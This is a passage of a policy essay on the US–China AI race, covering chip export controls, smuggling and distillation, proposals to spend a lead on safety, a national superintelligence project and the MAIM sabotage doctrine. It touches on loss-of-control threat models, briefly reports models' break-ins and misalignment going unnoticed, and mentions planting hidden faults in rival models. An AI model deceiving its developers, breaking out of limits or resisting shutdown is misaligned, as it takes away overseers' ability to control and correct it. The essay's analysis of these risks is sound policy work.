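Some safety methods make models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it turned language models into assistants that people would pay for. When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government promoted alignment as a way to remove a barrier to adoption and keep Britain's competitive edge. If customers trust a company's agents with more work, the company earns more and can spend the money on training its next model sooner.

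The usual reply is that companies would develop the profitable methods anyway, so a public grant brings them forward only a little. This is convincing for a £27 million fund in an industry that spends billions, and more so if the fund supports work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as verification. It is less convincing for training methods, because a rival under pressure will adopt a method more readily if it also improves the product. The research most likely to make Chinese models safer is therefore also the most likely to improve their performance.

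That trade can still be worthwhile. If a method makes both countries' models more useful by about the same amount, the lead between them barely changes, and each is less likely to have an accident that hurts the other. Matched safety research also made a pause last longer in Gan's model. Sharing is much harder to justify when a method adds a lot of capability but only improves scores on tests that may miss the real problem, because both countries would then move faster while believing they were safer than they are.

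## Export controls on AI chips and the use of a lead

Export controls on AI chips don't depend on a rival's choices, whereas published safety research makes a rival's models safer only if the rival chooses to use it. In theory, the United States limits how much compute China can get, Chinese developers fall further behind, and American developers spend part of the extra time on safety, which makes the first very powerful AI system less likely to be misaligned.

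Many supporters would want the controls even if nobody used the extra time for safety, because they also want to keep advanced AI from the Chinese army and police. But how much the controls help prevent misalignment depends heavily on how the leader uses its lead.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China without a licence, and restricted sales of equipment for making advanced chips. The limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchange data more slowly. In October 2023 the department restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much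 stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue.

The US government still allows H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress wants a firmer rule for Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The House's final version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also includes the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment such as the machines made by the Dutch company ASML. On 9 December Congress was on track to pass the package within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a similar measure out of that year's defence bill.

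### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The controls limit China's supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. An analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

One cause of China's lag in AI chip production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will make in 2028, its output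 would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). American sales could relieve much of the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

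The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best publicly available proprietary models. For each open model, it measures how many days earlier a proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

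Under the controls, the gap has halved from 128 days to 64, but AI now improves faster. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, 64 days now bring about as much progress as 128 days did when DeepSeek-R1 came out, so the gap in progress has stayed about the same. Nobody knows how small the gap would be if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei disagreed with the many people who took DeepSeek-R1's low cost as proof that the controls had failed, because the cost of AI had already been falling steadily. That steady decline answers the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant, but it also means that a follower can match an older American model with far fewer chips than the leader needed.

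### How large the lead is

Estimates of the American lead differ widely depending on whether they measure chips or models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the three largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the servers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings held.

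Cottier and Bye estimate the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one Nvidia H100. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a site with 7% of the leader's capacity is about 23 months behind. Yet on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

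Both figures can be right. A company needs enough chips to train one good model, which doesn't require the world's largest site. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. Followers already know which methods work, so they can skip some of the experiments that leaders had to run. Chinese developers also use American chips outside China and learn from the outputs of American models.

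Comparing the largest sites also exaggerates the difference between the two countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much. But their count includes ordinary data centres, and Huawei's chips do less work for each unit of electricity. The Ascend 910C is Huawei's best-selling chip in Cottier and Bye's figures, which imply that all the 910Cs sold by March 2026 would together provide only about 60% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

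The 93-day figure is also uncertain because Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models, and Anthropic says Chinese companies increasingly keep their best models private. The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months for both general capability and the length of tasks that models can complete.

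The difference in chips may matter more as AI takes over AI research, because the country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute would be the more important American advantage, although its forecast that Chinese models would catch up in 2025 was too early. The American lead may therefore grow, but for now the United States can use only the lead it has, which is perhaps three to seven months.

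### How chips and capabilities leak

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. A federal indictment also alleges that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped divert Nvidia's technology to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Hashim and colleagues report that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December that he had not known of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang on his earlier statement that he had counted every chip shipped to Megaspeed.

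Chinese companies can also rent the chips. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because the controls covered sales but not remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules on sales to foreign data centres and began requiring licences for five more countries.

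Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is another way around the chip shortage because it saves a developer much of the work of discovery. Anthropic says Chinese developers have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though it can break American companies' terms of use.

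An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, better account security at American companies might do more to preserve the American lead than stricter limits on chips. The two measures also support each other, because a developer still needs chips to train on the answers it collects.

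Chinese chips are beginning to do work that once needed Nvidia's. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Serving users is easier than training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Even if Chinese companies use domestic chips only to serve users, this frees their smuggled and rented American chips for training.

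*China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rental and distillation all at once in November. A model takes months to develop, so it is too early to say whether this has lengthened the lead.

### What people have said about spending a lead

Amodei, who heads a frontier AI company, now supports Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan to use part of a lead for safety. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. Semafor summarised his view as moving fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The essay doesn't specify how many months of the lead to use or who would decide.

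Anthropic estimated in May that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad, and distillation, and that this would give them "breathing room" to set rules for frontier AI. It also argues, plausibly, that a lead makes caution easier by reducing the pressure to rush releases and avoid regulation. But Anthropic doesn't promise to use any of the lead to develop AI more slowly, or propose a rule that would make other companies do so.

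In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei comes closer to saying how the time could be used. He wants outside testers to examine powerful models for loss of control and three other dangers, and the government to be able to block models that fail. But he treats the tests as a public safety issue and the lead as a geopolitical one, and doesn't connect the two. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, and a government that believes this has strong reason to keep its whole lead.

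That is closer to how American officials have talked. Trump was worried about the lead when he delayed his testing order. The order allows 30 days for a review, about a third of the 93 days in Raschka's comparison. Chhabra (2025) urged the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government with that goal would never consider its lead large enough to give up any of it.

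Critics of Amodei's essays find related weaknesses. Quartz interpreted the January essay as arguing that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. If so, no company will voluntarily use a lead to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology* but wants stronger calls to action. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai looks for the commercial and political interests behind the June essay. Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, just as Nvidia benefits if they can buy more. Amodei may still be right about chips, but that interest is a reason to want a binding commitment to use the lead to slow down.

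### What companies and governments did when they were ahead

Some companies have delayed releasing models while they were ahead, although their lead was over other American companies. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it spent six months making the model safer before release. Delaying these products gave researchers more time with the models, but neither company stopped working on stronger systems.

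A company can also spend compute on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, said that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI did not keep the promise even though it was widely considered the industry leader at the time.

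Anthropic made better use of its lead in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could fix their software before other people had similar models. The makers of Firefox patched more security flaws that month than in all of 2025. However, Anthropic restricted the release to limit misuse by hackers, and the restriction did little about misalignment.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had a much clearer lead as the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Americans would give up their bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first and rejected the plan. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations and kept building them afterwards.

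Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. The Baruch Plan is evidence against this, because the Soviet Union, the weaker side, preferred to finish its own bomb before accepting limits. The comparison is imperfect because a misaligned AI system would endanger its owner too, so China might want an agreement for its own sake. But it would still have to believe that the United States would give up its advantage later.

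### Why only a government can spend a national lead

American companies would have to slow down together to use the country's lead over China. If Anthropic alone stopped development for two months, other American companies would probably overtake it before a Chinese one did. A joint slowdown would require either a law or an agreement that survives an antitrust challenge.

Under the growth limits in the SAFE AI Act, a regulator could let companies improve their models only as fast as their safety work allows, and loosen or tighten the limit as the measured lead over China changes. But China may catch up during the bill's 18-month delay before the limits begin. The regulator would also need a reliable estimate of the lead, and published estimates range from about three to seven months.

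A lead in compute may be easier to use for safety than a lead in time. Suppose the United States had 14 times as much AI compute as China, the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger. If it put a quarter of its chips into safety research, it would still have more than ten times as much compute as China for everything else. American companies would lose money and some speed, but they would probably stay ahead. The extra chips would help only if safety research could use that many productively, and the hardest alignment problems still have no test that AI researchers could use to measure progress.

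Export controls could reduce the danger somewhat even if nobody uses the lead. With fewer chips, a Chinese developer builds weaker models and runs fewer copies, so a misaligned model could do less harm. Anthropic points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests as of 2025. But a developer short of chips also has fewer for testing, and the benefit ends once Chinese supply catches up.

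### Self-sufficiency, distrust and bargaining

Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their orders help pay for its next chips. If the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry, the lead they lengthen now will shrink later. Anthropic replies that China's large chip programmes began years before the controls. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imported chips would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. China has sometimes turned away American chips. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 China's internet regulator told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

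The controls have probably raised demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei is now limited by a lack of memory and advanced manufacturing equipment, not by demand. Large state spending has not yet solved either problem. The objection therefore applies more to controls on finished chips than to controls on the machines that make them.

The controls also affect how China interprets American talk of safety. In July 2026 the Chinese government denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Anthropic asks in a single paper for both stricter controls and a dialogue with Chinese experts on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the call for dialogue serves the call for controls, especially since a pause agreed while the United States is ahead would leave China in second place. Mowshowitz, who supports the controls, rejects an aggressively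 adversarial framing. The Decoder compared the June essay to a Cold War playbook in its headline. Even so, the controls have not stopped all contact, since American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in July.

Another objection is that a ban written into law is hard to use in negotiations. The president could offer China better chips in return for inspections or a pause, but not if Congress has forbidden the sale for 18 months. Congress could solve this with an exception for a verified safety agreement. In practice, the bigger threat to this leverage has been the White House, which gave up part of it in December 2025 for a share of Nvidia's revenue and got no safety commitment from China.

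Supporters also reply that control of the chip supply could make an agreement enforceable later. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make the most advanced chips or the machines and memory needed for them. As long as China depends on these companies, inspectors can use their sales records as a starting point for counting chips, and governments can cut off supplies if China breaks the agreement. If China made all its own chips, it could refuse a count, and other countries would have little to threaten it with.

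But this reply assumes that there are records of the chips. A licensed H200 has a known buyer, but inspectors don't know about the buildings that house smuggled ones. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. Inspectors could know less under a strict ban with a large black market than if Nvidia openly sold a limited number of older chips and tracked where they went. However, those sales would give China more compute during the months when the United States is supposed to be using its lead.

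## A national superintelligence project and the threat of sabotage

A government that wanted to use its lead in AI to finish first could take over development itself. In its November 2024 report to Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every intellectual task. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

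A national superintelligence project is the strongest form of racing, and most of its supporters want it in order to beat China. Some people also argue that one government project would be safer than several companies.

### The safety case for one project

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe how such a project could work. They run Gladstone AI, an American company that advises on AI and national security, and they interviewed over 100 specialists in a year. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If so, the American lead is worth little, because China could copy a model as its developer neared superintelligence, quietly sabotage the developer and finish the work itself. Many of their sources are anonymous and they redacted parts of the text, so readers can't easily judge how bad security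 is.

A secure project would slow this leakage, and in Gan's model slower leakage gives the leader more time before the follower catches up. Theft also matters for misalignment, because a thief gets the model without the people who know how it misbehaves.

A single project would also end the race between American companies, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors meant less risk. But this only works if the companies stop their own frontier work; otherwise the government has just added another competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the necessary compute, which would stop outside projects without nationalising any companies. Whether the Act allows this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

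Finally, a project without domestic competitors could stop when it found danger. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but describes what the project would need in order to stop:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list drawn up in advance.
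- Both engineers and leaders can order an emergency pause.
- Work moves to the next stage only after the team has made a positive case that it is safe.
- A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, can refuse permission to train a new model or give an existing one more access.
- A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people managing the risk don't also measure it.

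Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the American system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

These rules go further than anything American companies have accepted. A project founded to win a race might not obey them, and the original Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Its main purpose was to guard against a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly everyone else carried on. The project also failed to keep its secrets. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed so much information to Moscow that the first Soviet bomb closely copied an American one. Harris and Harris themselves want caution about control balanced against "an imperative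 for speed".

### Concentrated power and a visible target

A single government project that built superintelligence would give the people in charge of it enormous power. Harris and Harris accept that existing checks and balances were not designed for this, and want safeguards comparable to the nuclear chain of command so that no single person can use the system unchecked. That is an odd model, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

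Secrecy would also make misalignment harder to catch. METR and other outside evaluators can now publish at least some of their findings about competing companies. A classified project could shut them out, and everyone inside it might rely on the same flawed test. The risk monitors in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would help, but they would work for the government that wanted the project to succeed.

People object to government control for different reasons. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the free-market case against central management. Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for the state to seize the AI companies, but to take a dangerous technology away from their owners, not to help the security services win a race.

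The international drawback is that a rival could not ignore the project. Harris and Harris say the project should disrupt adversaries' similar projects from the start. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to see the project as a threat. Even without such a plan, the United States could not easily prove that it would leave China alone once it had superintelligence, because nobody could then hold it to that promise.

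### What Washington has adopted

By December 2026 the US government had adopted the language of a national superintelligence project but had not started one. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, its official website on the subject, states: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The government uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the statement does not commit it to building AI that outperforms the best experts.

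The US government's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, began in November 2025 and applies AI to science. The White House compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's and announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The programme spreads money across many research teams, whereas a Manhattan Project for AI would bring the best AI developers together under one command.

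The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October has four members and coordinates the government's work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). It does not build models, although its name suggests a national superintelligence project.

Private companies therefore still do the frontier work, but the slogans may matter abroad, because a Chinese reader of the website could miss that "Super Intelligence" includes ordinary chatbots.

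### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a rival would not let the United States finish a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that the plan wrongly assumes China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a shared catastrophe, without trying to stop it.

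They expect states to threaten sabotage instead. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, others disable its project, starting with covert action and escalating to open attack if that fails. Each state knows this, so none tries. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

They predict that states will behave this way. They also advise states to make the standoff safer by telling each other what would provoke an attack, agreeing on inspections, and not hardening their data centres so much that a rival panics.

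A rival has reason to sabotage the leading state's superintelligence project to prevent misalignment as well as dominance. If the leading state keeps control of the system, it can overpower its rivals, and if it loses control, the system may destroy them all. But threatening sabotage works only if the threat is credible and the rival can detect the project and stop it without starting a larger war.

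### What a rival can see, and when it would act

AI data centres are easy to find. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax, which makes the companies' work easier for foreign spies to observe.

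It is much harder to judge what happens inside the building. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection to MAIM. The satellite study of Huawei's Horinger site estimated the number of chips only to within a factor of four, and gave no information about what they were doing. Spies could learn more, but even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do. A project secure enough to satisfy Harris and Harris would also keep out the spies MAIM depends on.

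States could agree to inspections, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of attack gives a state the leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but can't get them without a working threat. A state could break the circle by starting with a threat tied to something visible, such as the size of a data centre, though this would differ from the threat Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

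"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that the line for sabotage should be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that AI's share of the research grows gradually, so a developer can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. At Anthropic, for example, METR credited AI with most of the recent speed-up, but people still ran the research. A foreign government would have to decide whether that was already too close to the line.

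The line may also come too late for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. MIRI points out that others think the transition could happen too fast for a rival to notice and react. Nobody has observed such a transition, so a government that relied on the longer estimate would be risking its security on a forecast.

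Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison supports their general point, but a state knows when it is attacking a power grid and can choose not to. A company training a more capable model may not know beforehand whether the result will cross a rival state's line, so its government could provoke that state by accident even while trying not to.

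### Whether sabotage would stop a determined state

Much of the dispute is about whether an attack would stop a project or only delay it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI development is vulnerable because it relies on a few large sites and fragile supply chains. MIRI answers that developers can restart their work after most kinds of interference. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme but probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept building AI, but more slowly. Those games are a small sample, and the players' choices reflect what they thought plausible.

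Michael Mazarr of RAND and two colleagues argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats that criticism and proposes an alternative. However, a rival might not need to hit every site if most training took place at a few large ones.

The threat of delay may be too weak to deter a state from racing. The RAND critics observed that a state that stops voluntarily loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose to an attack, so it has little reason not to try. Suppose a state values an unstopped project at 20, a sabotaged one at −1, and not racing at 0. Racing is then the better choice unless sabotage succeeds more than about 95% of the time. If the attacker also punishes the state, so that the value of failure falls to −20, a success rate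 above 50% is enough to deter it. MIRI expects states to be pushed towards this kind of punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and considers it much more dangerous than sabotage alone.

The threat of sabotage is a stronger deterrent when the state's leaders fear misalignment. If they believe that a project that isn't stopped has a 40% chance of ending in a loss of control, which they value at −20, the project's average value falls from 20 to 4, and sabotage needs to succeed only 80% of the time to deter them. Deterrence would then depend partly on what leaders believe about their own AI, and evidence of misalignment could strengthen it more than new ways to attack would.

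Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is useful even if the targeted state continues its project, because the state has to spend money on protection, and threats against especially risky methods may steer it towards safer ones. But sabotage can also lead a state to expand its work and hide it better. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme.

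### Whether anyone would dare

China might reasonably fear the response to an attack on American soil. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy as an example of a vague threat that works. If the threat does work, it deters China from the sabotage that MAIM requires.

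Governments also treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms can change, but the first state to act on the new norm would do so before its rival had accepted it.

Supporters of MAIM would have states begin with small, deniable attacks, to limit retaliation and give both sides time to back down. Putting data centres in remote places would reduce the number of people an attack could kill. The RAND critics fear that the two governments would become almost paranoid about each other, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates this danger with or without their proposal. They are right that states may be tempted to attack anyway, but an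 official doctrine of sabotage could increase the temptation, because each side would have to prepare attacks and assume that the other was doing the same.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney gives rough probabilities for the prediction: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down in response. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's judgements, and the result depends on the six-month threshold, which is about as long as most estimates of the American lead. A successful attack could therefore let China catch up, so American officials might see it as an attempt to take the lead, whatever China said about safety.

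### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI meets none of them clearly. Four matter most here.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A gradual change in how much research AI does |
| What the other side can see | Missiles in flight | Data centres, but little of what the models can do |
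| What the response achieves | Near-certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |
| Whether the technology can act by itself | No | Possibly |

Mazarr makes the more fundamental objection that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence stable. Neither superpower could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained by going first. MAIM works only if both sides can strike first successfully, so in a crisis, a state that expects to lose its project has a reason to attack its rival's project first.

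Hendrycks and Khoja say their critics judge MAIM by the wrong standard, because it relies on stopping a project in advance and does not need retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The distinction between prevention and retaliation answers the complaint that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for mutual destruction, but it also means decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would work.

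The closer precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which have mostly targeted weaker countries without nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the Kennedy administration considered action against China's programme and asked whether the Soviet Union would help. Soviet leaders were not interested, and the United States did not attack before China's first test in 1964. Unlike today, China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that the United States was able to tolerate a Chinese bomb, while no state would tolerate a rival's superintelligence. But leaders would then have to be sure of AI's power before they had seen it.

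Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy more generally. Both proposals in this section depend on such an analogy, with the race to a decisive weapon taken from 1945 and the standoff that follows taken from the decades after it.

### Whether deterrence makes AI safer

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a standoff to postpone superintelligence and prevent many losses of control. They suggest drawing the line at fully automated research, when people would oversee AI least. A state that stayed behind that line for fear of attack would therefore also reduce its own risk of losing control.

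But the fear of dominance depends on the gap between the two states. In a reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM wrote that states have less reason to attack if they are confident the gap will stay small. Two countries could therefore develop equally dangerous AI side by side without provoking each other. Loss of control is supposed to be a separate reason to attack, but a foreign government would have to recognise that a project was misaligned. Anthropic at first failed to recognise misalignment in its own models' break-ins.

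How much a delay helps depends on what people do with it. In Gan's model, six months of safety research would reduce the later danger by about 40%. But safety researchers use the same data centres as everyone else, so an attack could stop their work too. Threatened developers might also hide their projects or hurry to finish before an attack, and either would limit testing. Delaney notes that China could plant hidden faults in American models, or claim to have done so, to make the United States distrust them. If developers deployed a sabotaged model anyway, it would be less predictable.

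MAIM helps alignment most if it leads to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a reliable way to detect and stop violations, and that inspections backed by the threat of sabotage could provide one. MIRI would keep the threat but apply it earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which outsiders can watch more easily. States would then act long before a dangerous system existed, but this would delay some of AI's other benefits. Plan A, the proposed five-year pause, has its own version, called "mutually assured compute destruction".

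Researchers at RAND mostly prefer protecting a country's own AI projects to threatening those of its rivals. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses and hardens its own. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many steps, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between war and surrender. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, and say that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress.

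Resilience would probably reduce the risk of war, and protection against cyberattacks would also make it harder for a misaligned model to spread. But resilience does little to stop anyone building such a model. It also makes a later pause harder to agree, because inspectors would have more trouble finding and counting data centres that a government has hidden and dispersed to survive an attack.

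## China's rules for its own AI developers

The arguments for racing, chip controls and threats of sabotage all rely partly on the belief that China will not slow down its own AI developers. In one respect China already restricts them more than the United States does, because a Chinese company must complete a filing with the government before it can offer a chatbot to the public. But the binding rules are almost entirely about the content of a model's answers, and the government's plans for dealing with a loss of control over AI appear mainly in documents that companies don't have to follow.

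### Rules about content

China has no comprehensive AI law. Regulators write narrow rules for one technology or problem at a time. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026) calls this approach "small-incision". The most important rules for developers are the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Companies must file any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. They completed national filings for 446 services in 2025, bringing the total to 748 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026).

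To file, a company has to test its model under the national standard for generative AI security. The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also requires at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The 31 risks include incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but not a model deceiving its developer or resisting being switched off.

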